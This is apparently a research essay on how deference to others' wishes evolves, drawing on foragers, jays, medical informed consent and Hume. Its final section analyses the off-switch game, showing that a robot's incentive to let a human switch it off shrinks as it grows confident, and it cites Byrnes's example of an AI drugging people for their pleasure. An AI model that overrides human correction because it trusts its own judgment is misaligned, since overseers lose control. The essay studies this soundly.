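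This account comes closer to explaining deference than the possession game does, because these foragers resented being told what to do, presumably even when it was for their own good. But being laughed at for giving orders teaches a person caution rather than kindness. Boehm argued in *Moral Origins* (2012) that generations of punishing bullies favoured people who took the group's rules to heart, since they were less likely to get into trouble. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many bullies early humans killed or drove out, or how heritable bullying was.

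Other researchers doubt that recent foragers are a good guide to ancient ones. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that some foragers of that period may have lived in large, settled and unequal societies. More recently, foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves. Even in egalitarian bands, equality often held mainly among adult men, who could still overrule their wives and children. If Boehm is right about the mechanism, we should expect this, since people would win respect for their choices to the extent that they could band together to defend them.

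### Keeping partners

People can also respond to a bossy companion by finding another one. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that human fairness evolved because people chose whom to cooperate with. Hunters who shared meat fairly did best, because those who took too much lost partners to fairer hunters, and those who gave too much away gained partners but got little from them.

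Their paper is mostly about fair shares, but its argument also applies to people who overrule others. Suppose a foraging trip is worth 6 to a woman if she chooses her own tasks and 4 if her partner chooses for her. If she loses 1 by finding a new partner, she does better to leave, because 6 − 1 is more than 4. If she loses 3, she does better to stay and put up with him.

Both figures are the woman's own valuations. Her partner may sincerely believe that she is better off doing as he says, but his belief won't keep her from leaving. Partner choice therefore rewards people for giving others what they value, which makes it the clearest evolutionary reason to expect deference rather than benevolence by one's own standard. It may even favour some attention to extrapolated preferences. A drunk man is annoyed when a friend takes away his car keys, but he may value the friend more the next morning.

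Experiments confirm that people behave better when others are choosing partners. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans*, found that participants gave away more money when an observer would use their gifts to decide whom to work with. This shows that people compete to seem generous, but it doesn't test whether they also compete to seem undemanding. Partner choice also does little for people who can't leave, such as small children and prisoners.

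It is also unclear why partner choice should make people care about each other's wishes rather than just act as if they did. Baumard and colleagues think that the safest way to seem moral is to be moral, since a cheat has to judge every time whether anyone will find out. Soares disagrees in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), arguing that a mind could attract allies without adopting any of their values. It could have a long record of honesty, be readable by others, or merge completely with its allies. A forager who always keeps promises could promise not to overrule anyone and find plenty of partners without caring what they want.

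Byrnes has suggested why humans evolved to want good relations with others for their own sake, rather than only because they are useful. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, although they know that the damage will harm them later. Knowing that something is useful motivates people less than wanting it does. Someone who wants to be on good terms with his neighbours will therefore usually do better than someone who has to remember why that is useful. Byrnes does not expect this to hold for a mind that plans much better than people do.

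### Looking after children

Care for relatives is probably much older than any of this, and it points the other way. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when

r · b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. A parent and child have an r of one half, so a sacrifice that costs the parent one future offspring pays if it gains the child more than two.

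In the rule, b is measured in offspring, and there is no term for what the child wants. A mother who takes poisonous berries away from a toddler who wants them will have more grandchildren than one who lets him eat them. His wants matter to her only as evidence of what he needs. If he cries for milk, for example, he probably needs it.

Parents don't think in numbers of grandchildren, of course. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, two economists who study how families pass on culture, assume instead that parents have "imperfect empathy". In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), parents want a good life for their children but judge that life by their own tastes. If x_j is the life that a child with tastes j will choose, a parent with tastes i values it at

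V_ij = u_i(x_j)

The same formula describes Shaw's man with the chocolate ice cream, but he may have made a mistake, whereas these parents know that their children may have other tastes. Suppose a mother values a life in music at 10 and a life in accountancy at 4, while her daughter values music at 3 and accountancy at 9. The daughter becomes an accountant, and her mother values the result at 4, although she knows that her daughter values it at 9.

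In the model, the mother cannot choose her daughter's career, but she can try to influence her daughter's tastes beforehand. If her efforts succeed with probability d, and otherwise the child copies a random adult, the child ends up with the mother's tastes with probability

d + (1 − d) · q

where q is the share of adults who have those tastes. If nine adults in ten love music, the mother can do nothing and still have a 90% chance of a musical daughter. If only two in ten do, her chance is 20% without any effort, and 60% if d is 0.5. Parents in a minority therefore have more reason to make an effort, which may help to explain why small religions last.

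Bisin and Verdier assume imperfect empathy without trying to prove it. In a later study of religion and marriage in the United States (2004), they and Giorgio Topa estimated that Protestants, Catholics and Jews all strongly preferred that their children share their faith. This fits the assumption, but a parent who believes that only one faith leads to heaven may want this for the child's sake rather than as a matter of the parent's own taste.

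If human kindness to strangers is mostly parental care extended beyond the family, we should expect it to be paternalistic. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy may have started with a mother's love for her children or love between siblings.

### Jays that feed their mates

Mates are not usually close relatives, and either can often leave. Male Eurasian jays feed their mates during courtship. *Evidence suggesting that desire-state attribution may govern food sharing in Eurasian jays* (Ostojić, Shaw and colleagues, 2013) tests whether a male gives his mate the food she currently wants.

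Like people, jays tire of a food after eating a lot of it. The researchers let a female eat her fill of one kind of insect larva while her mate watched. They then let him choose between that kind and another to give her. Males tended to choose the kind their mates hadn't just eaten. Males that hadn't been able to see the meal showed no such tendency, even though their mates had eaten just as much, so the males weren't simply responding to how their mates behaved when offered food.

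A 2014 follow-up tested males that had eaten their fill of one food. A male's own appetite influenced what he gave but did not completely determine it. His position seems much like that of the preschoolers who found it harder to choose a present for their mother while their own wish was unsatisfied.

A simpler explanation is that males follow a rule such as "don't offer her what she has just eaten", which requires no idea of what she wants. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), whose team included Ostojić, ran five experiments, some of them replications, and found little evidence for earlier reports that jays consider what a watching bird wants when they hide food from it. Their paper concerned hiding food, not sharing it, so it doesn't refute the feeding study, but it is a reason to want a larger repeat of that study.

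If the feeding result holds, male jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago, can adjust what they feed a mate to her changing wants. That would suggest that one part of deference evolves fairly easily. However, the experiment doesn't test restraint, because a male jay presumably has no view about which larva would be better for his mate.

### Sympathy and approval

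These explanations leave open what people feel when they defer. Byrnes has proposed an answer in a series of essays that begins with *Social drives 1* (2025). He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem makes people feel good or bad in response to the feelings of others. He divides its effects into four. Two concern enemies, and the other two, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, concern friends and people one admires.

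Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to be suffering. It responds to how the friend feels, which may differ from what the friend wants. Byrnes points out that it gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend into a machine that simulates a happy life, against the friend's wishes. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI with only this motive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Sympathy Reward is therefore a simple form of own-standard benevolence, with pleasure as the standard.

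A person's Approval Reward responds to how other people feel about them. Suppose a man thinks of drugging his friend's coffee. Byrnes thinks that imagining the friend finding out and being furious with him would be unpleasant in itself. People imagine others' reactions to them so often, perhaps thousands of times a day, that they come to take pride in being the kind of person who wouldn't drug a friend. This pride can hold them back even when nobody would ever know. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs Sympathy Reward when the two conflict, which is why few people drug their friends.

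In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes uses this idea to explain Christiano's remark that ordinary helpers try something else if their help is unwelcome. He agrees that people would say this, but thinks they would say it because they have Approval Reward. A mind without it might see no reason to stop giving unwelcome help.

Approval Reward can also mislead people who assume that others share their tastes. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the last opponent in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches anyway, says again that he doesn't care, and leaves. The boy is overjoyed and thanks him. He wants to please the adult but assumes the adult finds the game as exciting as he does. He has a motive to defer to the adult's preferences but doesn't know what they are, which may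 also have been true of the 14-month-olds with the crackers.

Approval Reward doesn't always favour respect for other people's choices, because its effect depends on whose approval a person cares about. Byrnes notes that it can make people proud of honesty or of ruthlessness, depending on what their friends admire. A missionary who baptises a child against the parents' wishes may feel proud if he thinks of his fellow missionaries, and ashamed only if he cares what the parents think.

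The proposal is highly speculative. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would signal to the circuit whether someone is a friend or an enemy. Each "reward" is his name for a loose cluster of situations, and he says that his newer ideas about using them in AI badly need scrutiny. The proposal is also hard to test by watching people. The Cologne participants who left a stranger's choices alone had little to gain from the stranger's good opinion, but Byrnes could answer that they imagined the stranger's approval. If imagined approval counts, the theory can explain almost any act of restraint. One useful test would be whether people who feel a lot of sympathy but care little what others think of them are unusually willing to override someone for that person's own good, as the proposal implies.

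### Was it an accident?

If respect for other people's preferences took an unlikely series of events, few other minds will have it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness did, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book. In their account, our ancestors needed to predict one another and could use their own brains as models because other people's brains were so similar. This modelling also triggered their own feelings, so they winced when someone else dropped a rock on a toe. Friendship and family love broadened into a general goodwill because our ancestors weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. An alien species better at arithmetic might have felt warmly towards relatives who shared 50% of its genes, less so towards those who shared 12.5%, and not at all towards strangers.

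Yudkowsky and Soares add that culture mattered too. Christians who believed that God had made everyone played a large part in ending slavery, and it is too early to tell whether a society can go on valuing everyone equally for centuries without such a religion. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They think an AI, whose training would involve a different set of accidents, is much less likely to care about them.

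*Niceness is unnatural* adds that minds that adopt some of each other's values might still differ in ways that matter, such as how much they adopt, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they notice. Soares also expects such values to change when a mind reflects on them. For example, an AI that notices it is nice only to people it can see could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or to nobody.

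Christiano was answering a list by Yudkowsky, which Christiano summarised as about ten facts about humans, such as that they trade favours, usually live among allies and use empathy to understand each other. He took Yudkowsky to conclude that perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, and practically no AIs. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated facts each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some features that make them kinder too. And the more separate causes there are, the more their effects average out, so the less likely it is that humans are an extreme case.

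The disagreement depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an independent 50% chance of being present in a given species.

| How many of the ten causes kindness requires | Chance that a species is kind |
|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% |
| At least five | 62% |
| At least eight | 5.5% |
| All ten | 0.1% |

Christiano thinks the causes simply add up, and he is interested in very small amounts of kindness, so he is near the top of the table. Soares thinks the details have to fit together, which puts him nearer the bottom. Neither has much evidence about this. Christiano found one argument for pessimism compelling, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. But he thought the continued training would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage during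 training. One reader came to think the chance of kind aliens was above 5%, but still expected AIs to lack kindness because their training continues as they become clever.

Most of this argument is not specific to deference. Wincing at another's pain gives a creature a reason to stop the pain, but not a reason to ask first what the other wants. Goodwill toward people in general can be as paternalistic as a parent's. Christian universalism sometimes worked against deference. Yudkowsky and Soares write that missionaries cared about people and wanted to save them from hell, so they converted them by persuasion where they could and by force where they couldn't. Soares's questions about how much of another's values to adopt do concern deference, but a benefactor with its own standard also has to decide whom to help and how much.

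Christiano defined kindness as helping weak agents get what they want, so his conclusion is about respecting preferences. But of the causes he mentions, only trading favours clearly encourages this, because a trader has to offer what the other side wants. The other causes might equally well produce a mind that benefits people by its own standard, whether or not they want it to.

His argument from many causes can be repeated with four causes of deference alone: fear of a fight, resistance from the group, the loss of partners and the wish for approval. If each had an independent 50% chance of producing deference in a species, the chance that at least one did would be about 94%. But they are not independent, because the first three all require that other people can fight back, band together or leave, and the fourth may have evolved because they can. If there is only a 50% chance that a mind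 develops among others with such power, and the four causes do nothing without it, the chance of deference falls to about 47%. Care for children doesn't depend on such power, since babies can do almost nothing to a parent who ignores their wishes. A mind that develops without equals may therefore be more likely to have own-standard benevolence than deference. It is also unclear whether deference lasts in a mind that outgrows its equals.

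Even if deference had an unlikely history, that would not make it complex in the sense of taking long to describe. The rule "drive on the left" is very short, although Britain follows it for reasons that go back centuries, and the outcome could easily have been different.

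## What does medicine's move from paternalism to informed consent show?

The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, adopted in 1847, advised doctors to warn a patient's friends in good time if the patient was in danger of dying, and to warn the patient only "if absolutely necessary". Even then, someone else should break the news if possible, because it was especially alarming from a doctor. This advice was meant kindly, because according to the *Code* a doctor's words or manner could shorten a sick person's life. Doctors therefore had a duty to avoid anything that might discourage the patient.

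Patients also owed their doctor "prompt and implicit" obedience, and were not to let their own "crude opinions" affect whether they followed his prescriptions. They could choose their doctor, and dismiss him if they explained why. The freedom to leave a bossy partner may have helped humans to respect one another's choices, but it did these patients little good, because a patient who didn't know he had cancer couldn't leave his doctor for hiding it.

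Doctors concealed things from patients long before the Association existed. The psychiatrist Jay Katz, in *Informed Consent*, quotes Hippocrates' advice to doctors to conceal "most things from the patient". *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, says that a French doctor, Samuel de Sorbière, considered telling patients the truth in 1672 but decided that it might seriously damage medical practice and would not catch on. The Association took its wording almost directly from an 1803 book by the English doctor Thomas Percival, and kept its code largely unchanged until it replaced the code with the *Principles of Medical Ethics* in 1957.

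Doctors are a useful test case for how readily well-meaning people defer to others' preferences, because most doctors wanted to help their patients and the profession's views on informed consent changed within living memory.

### What doctors told people with cancer

American doctors changed their minds about telling patients that they had cancer, but most patients had wanted to know even before that. The table combines earlier surveys, described in *Communication* (Tomori, Angelos and Bennett), with a survey reported in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979).

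| Published | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 100 patients with cancer | 89% preferred to know |
| 1950 | 100 patients not known to have cancer | 82% preferred to know |
| 1957 | Patients and relatives at a Wisconsin tumour clinic | 87% said patients should be told |
| 1961 | Doctors at Michael Reese Hospital, Chicago | 90% preferred not to tell |
| 1979 | 264 medical staff at a university hospital | 97% preferred to tell |

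In 1977, Novack and colleagues sent the questionnaire from Donald Oken's 1961 survey to 699 hospital doctors. Only 38% replied, and doctors who believed in telling patients their diagnosis may have been more likely to answer. But even if everyone who didn't reply preferred concealment, 37% of the 699 would have preferred telling, compared with at most 10% of the doctors who answered Oken. The two surveys covered different hospitals, and both asked what doctors preferred, which may differ from what they did.

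The doctors in Oken's survey could have known what patients wanted, since the 1950 results had appeared in a surgical journal. But many doctors feared that telling patients they had cancer would destroy their hope. In a 1953 survey of 444 Philadelphia doctors, one described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned he had cancer, then lost interest in life, declined rapidly and died. A doctor with that fear can know that a patient wants the truth and still withhold it.

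Doctors in both surveys said they relied mainly on clinical experience, although it had led the two groups to opposite policies. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still acting on emotional conviction, without proper studies to support it. The doctors in the later survey gave more credit to their training than the earlier ones had, and said they were less likely to let research change their minds.

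Doctors were still much less open about how long patients had to live. George Annas, who writes about health law, cites a 1982 survey in which 85% of Americans said they would want a realistic estimate if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year. For a patient with advanced lung cancer, 13% of doctors would give plain statistics. Another 28% would say they couldn't be sure, but that people in this position usually live no longer than a year.

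In 1996 researchers asked doctors what they would tell particular patients dying of cancer. According to UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients*, they would give their best guess in 37% of cases and refuse to be precise in 23%, even if the patient asked. In the other 40% they would give an estimate they knew was wrong, usually much too long.

### Consent in the courts

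American law has long treated operating without consent as a form of assault, even if the operation succeeds. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), heard by the Court of Appeals of New York, Mary Schloendorff said she had agreed only to an examination under ether and had forbidden any operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. She developed gangrene in her arm and lost some fingers. The doctors disputed her account, but the court had to assume it was true. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". But Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital, which was not responsible for what its surgeons did.

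According to the LSU Law Center, Cardozo required only bare consent. A surgeon needed the patient's permission but didn't have to explain the risks. Patients could refuse, but that was of little use to those who didn't know there was anything to object to.

The phrase "informed consent" entered American law in 1957, through the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo's doctors had injected dye into his aorta for an X-ray, and admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court said that a doctor must not withhold facts that a patient needs for an "intelligent consent", or play down known dangers to obtain it. But it allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risks, because a nervous patient might refuse an operation that was hardly dangerous, or be so frightened that the operation became more dangerous. The trial judge had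 told the jury about a broad duty to disclose, and the appeal court wanted the jury at the retrial to hear about this discretion too.

At the time, most American courts asked only whether a doctor had told the patient what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Since most doctors believed in disclosing little, Katz thought this rule hardly threatened them.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a different approach. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without mentioning a risk of paralysis, which Spence put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell out of bed, and within hours he was almost completely paralysed from the waist down. Spence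 testified that mentioning such a risk was bad practice because it might put patients off surgery they needed, or upset them so much that the surgery failed.

The court ruled that the law must set the standard for disclosure, because otherwise doctors alone would decide what patients could know. Katz thought the ruling still left doctors a good deal of control. A doctor could stay silent if the information would threaten the patient's wellbeing, and a patient could sue only if the undisclosed risk occurred. The patient also had to show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment, regardless of what the patient would have chosen. Katz objected that the right to choose "may be precisely the right to be an 'unreasonable' person".

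The UK Supreme Court changed Britain's rule later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. There was a 9–10% risk that its shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor, Dina McLellan, did not tell her this, because the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small and she thought most women who were told would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder did get stuck, and loss of oxygen caused cerebral palsy.

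McLellan withheld the information partly because she expected women who had it to choose a caesarean, so she hadn't misjudged what they wanted. That makes her a clearer example of benefiting people by one's own standard than the doctors who answered Oken's survey, some of whom may have thought that patients would rather not know.

The Scottish courts had decided in McLellan's favour because a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second half of the test protects some of the "unreasonable" people Katz had in mind. A doctor may still withhold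 information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but may not use this exception to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is bad for her.

Cardozo stated his rule in one sentence. A century later, the rule also had to specify which risks and alternatives count, whose opinion of them matters, and what to do about emergencies and people who would rather not know. The UK Supreme Court added that doctors can't satisfy the rule by overwhelming patients with technical details or getting them to sign a form. Any careful doctor would need some of this detail, but some of it is there to stop doctors who don't want to defer to patients from evading the rule.

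### Patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient can't give informed consent, so someone else has to decide. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate or doctor chooses what is best for the patient. Substituted judgment is a form of deferential kindness, while the best-interests standard, in its plain form, is own-standard benevolence.

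In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court let the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent coma-like state, decide whether to remove her ventilator, based on what she would have wanted. This standard is called substituted judgment. Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would have wanted, and they can't apply the standard at all if the patient has never been able to form a view. Britain's House of Lords faced the second problem in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority*, which concerned the sterilisation of a woman who was mentally unable to consent. It ruled that the operation would be lawful if it was in her best interests.

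The two standards have since moved closer together in England. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides what is in a person's best interests must consider that person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, as far as they can find them out.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further. Under Article 12, people with disabilities "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Governments must give them the support they need to use it, and any measures must respect "the rights, will and preferences of the person". The article does not mention best interests. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that when nobody can find out what an adult wants, decisions should be based on the best interpretation of the adult's will and preferences, not on their best interests. Australia, Canada and Norway have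 declared that they understand the article to allow others to decide for a person in some circumstances.

### Why doctors changed

*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* (2021) calls the causes of medical paternalism's decline notoriously hard to identify. Katz considered informed consent "a creature of law and not a medical prescription". In his account, the American medical profession had never encouraged doctors to discuss ordinary treatment with patients, and judges didn't realise how strongly doctors believed in silence.

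But court rulings don't easily explain why doctors started telling people they had cancer. Novack and colleagues' survey took place only five years after *Canterbury*, when most states that had considered the question still let doctors set the standard for disclosure. The main cases were also about disclosing the risks of treatment, not the diagnosis. Fear of lawsuits may still have made doctors more open, since Katz noted that the courts had alarmed them more than the rulings could explain.

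Research scandals may have contributed. In 1972 Americans learned that for forty years the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis so that it could study the disease. Such scandals help explain the strict rules on consent to research, but they explain the change in ordinary care less well. The American Medical Association had accepted consent for experimental treatment by 1966, mostly because of government requirements, but did not extend it to all patients.

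Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), put more weight on social change. In the 1960s and 1970s, Americans were demanding rights as citizens, women and consumers, and it would have been odd if they had made no demands as patients. Katz also thought consumer law had influenced judges. Social change fits the timing of the shift in the surveys, but so do most of the other explanations.

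Better treatment could also explain why doctors became more open, even if they didn't become more deferential. When doctors could do little about cancer, telling patients they had it seemed to bring only despair. As treatment improved, patients had a reason to come forward early and cooperate, which is easier for people who know what is wrong with them. A doctor who cared only about keeping patients alive would therefore have become more open. Katz mentions growing evidence that informed patients cope better with pain and cooperate more.

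Telling patients how long they have left is a better test of deference, because it helps them plan but seldom helps the doctor treat them. Doctors were still reluctant to do this in 1982 and 1996, partly because such estimates are often wrong. But that doesn't explain why some doctors would give a figure they didn't believe. Better treatment and new ideas about what helps patients may therefore explain much of the change in the cancer surveys.

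Doctors also had less generous reasons for silence. Katz suspected that they did not want patients to see how uncertain medicine was and how much doctors disagreed. He also suspected that they did not want patients to lose their faith in doctors, which itself helps people recover. Silence also preserved doctors' power. Some of the change may therefore have corrected self-interest rather than misguided kindness.

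Some doctors changed their minds without compulsion. They gave more credit to their training in 1977, which suggests that teachers were passing on the new view. Others resisted. Lipkin (1979), a doctor, argued in the *Newsweek* article *On Telling Patients the Truth* that always telling the truth is easy to make attractive if one overlooks how complicated relations between doctors and patients are. By 1998 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, was already giving guidance broadly similar to what the UK Supreme Court required in 2015. But McLellan still kept silent in 1999, and the court thought a legal duty was necessary to make even hurried or uncommunicative doctors stop and talk to their patients.

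### Telling the family first

Some patients want their doctors to give bad news to their families instead of them. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured.

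| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57%) and many Mexican Americans (45%) also thought the family should decide about life support. Mexican Americans who spoke more English and had more "Anglo" friends were more likely than the others to want the patient to hear the diagnosis (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide. People can apparently adopt the American approach to telling patients the diagnosis without adopting its approach to who decides.

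If a woman would rather leave such things to her son, a doctor who insists on telling her that she is dying is not deferring to her. But a doctor who assumes she feels this way because she is Korean would often be wrong, since 47% of the Korean Americans wanted the patient to know the diagnosis. Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis in Greece* (2013) reports that Greece's 2005 code of medical ethics similarly lets patients decide how much they hear, though those who choose to hear nothing must name someone to be told instead.

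Surveys in Japan suggest that doctors there who told families first were not simply overriding their patients' wishes. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, a review from Saudi Arabia, describes a comparison of doctors and patients in Japan and the United States. Most of the Americans in both groups thought that a patient should hear of an incurable cancer before the family does, but only a minority of the Japanese doctors and patients agreed.

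Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, surveyed 246 voters in Tokyo. Of those who wanted to hear everything about a diagnosis without delay, 70% would still accept the doctor's discretion and 66% would accept their family's decision. A doctor who withheld a diagnosis from these people would go against their wish to know but respect their willingness to let someone else decide.

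China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, also gives the family a role. Doctors must explain the risks of surgery to the patient and obtain consent, but if explaining them to the patient is impossible or inadvisable, they explain them to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. Whether this defers to the patient's preferences depends on who decides that telling the patient is inadvisable, and why.

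Elsewhere, some doctors still decide for themselves what to conceal from patients. *Disclosing the Truth*, a 2013 review, found that concealment was still usual in various countries. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* (2021) surveyed 164 doctors in Amman. The answers suggest that those who were not always truthful considered silence ethical and good for patients' health, much as the American Medical Association had in 1847. Most of the doctors nevertheless seemed to welcome the idea of a law requiring them to tell the truth.

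*Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran* (2017), a review of 21 studies, found that some doctors there believed in telling patients their diagnosis and others concealed it. In one study, 85% of the doctors and nurses thought patients should know.

### A late change and a quick one

On one reading of this history, deference is hard for benefactors to acquire. For over two thousand years, doctors knew how to ask patients what they wanted but seldom thought it wise. They changed only when courts, governments and social movements were pressing them, and many still avoided telling dying patients how long they had left. On this view, good intentions alone won't make a powerful benefactor defer, at least when its beneficiaries can't see what it is hiding.

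On the other reading, deference spread as soon as patients could make themselves heard. Opinion among surveyed doctors reversed in 16 years, less than one medical career, and American doctors have not gone back to routinely hiding cancer diagnoses from patients. The law has also moved toward deference, from requiring only consent to applying the test in *Montgomery*.

The first reading fits the timing better. Patients had told researchers what they wanted by 1950, but this gave them no power over their doctors, and the doctors who answered Oken eleven years later still preferred silence. The speed of the change still matters, because doctors' basic motives can't have altered much between 1961 and 1977. Most of them presumably respected the wishes of their friends and colleagues all along, and had to extend that attitude to patients, whom they had been treating as children. This suggests that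 deference is easy to add to a human mind, but not that it would be as easy to add to a mind that had never deferred to anyone.

Medicine's move to informed consent also can't show what doctors would do if nobody could sue them. A surgeon who lists every risk may respect the patient's right to choose or only want to avoid a lawsuit, and the patient hears the same list either way. Countries where patients' expectations have changed but the law hasn't would provide a better test. Doctors also belong to one profession, train together and copy one another, so a change among thousands of them may be little more than one example of benefactors learning to defer.

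## Does deference fade as the benefactor becomes more capable?

A patient today can sue a doctor who ignores her wishes. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures with no such power. They live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we would be bound "by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

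Hume thought justice exists because it is useful. Rules about property keep the peace between people who could otherwise hurt one another, much as respect for possession does in Maynard Smith's game. Nobody needs such rules with creatures that can't cause trouble, so only our compassion would protect them.

A growing gap in knowledge and power between benefactor and beneficiary might therefore affect kindness and justice differently. Gentle usage is close to own-standard benevolence, because the strong decide what counts as gentle. Under justice, the weak have a claim to keep what is theirs, whatever the strong think they should do with it. Deferential kindness includes this limit on the benefactor's judgment, but also involves helping. If Hume is right, a benefactor that becomes far more capable than its beneficiaries may stay kind but stop deferring.

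Baier (1980) notes in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume did not require rough equality of power in his earlier *Treatise*. She also points out that children have rights and benefit from laws, although they had no part in making them. On her charitable reading, the rules that the strong make for themselves may happen to protect the weak, but the weak can't depend on it.

Hume's creatures have nothing to offer us, but a benefactor may consult weaker people because they know something it doesn't. AI researchers have worked out when that reason continues to apply.

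### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human by the human's own values, but is uncertain what those values favour. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow the act or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth either +2 or −2 to the human, who knows which, and let p be the robot's confidence that it is +2. Switching off is worth 0. On average,

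acting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

deferring is worth 2p

Suppose an act is worth 2 if it is good, −2 if it is bad and 0 if it is stopped. If a robot defers, a human stops the act whenever it would be bad. When the robot is 60% confident that the act is good, acting is worth 0.4 on average and deferring is worth 1.2. At 99% confidence, the values are 1.96 and 1.98. With confidence p, a robot that would otherwise act gains 2(1 − p) by deferring. This gain is never negative, but it shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes surer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, whatever values the act might have.

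Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth

2p(1 − ε) − 2(1 − p)ε = 2p − 2ε

and the robot should defer only if 1 − p > ε, which means that its own doubt is greater than the human's error rate.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
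| 90% | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In this model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of the model, a person errs 12% of the time when the act is worth +2 or −2, but only 1.8% of the time when it is worth +4 or −4. A robot that is 95% confident in its own judgment should then act alone when the stakes are small and ask the person when they are large. This is encouraging if people do judge large matters better, but they may not, because the largest decisions are often the least familiar.

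Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

The condition also suggests why a benefactor who cares about people's preferences should keep asking for longer than one who follows a standard such as health. People usually know what they want better than they know what will keep them well. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, a surrogate with the average accuracy of 68% should defer to any patient who can speak and is wrong about her own wishes less than 32% of the time. A doctor who cares only about blood pressure may be 95% sure of the right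 pill, and would learn little from a patient's reluctance to take it.

### Orders, mistakes and misleading answers

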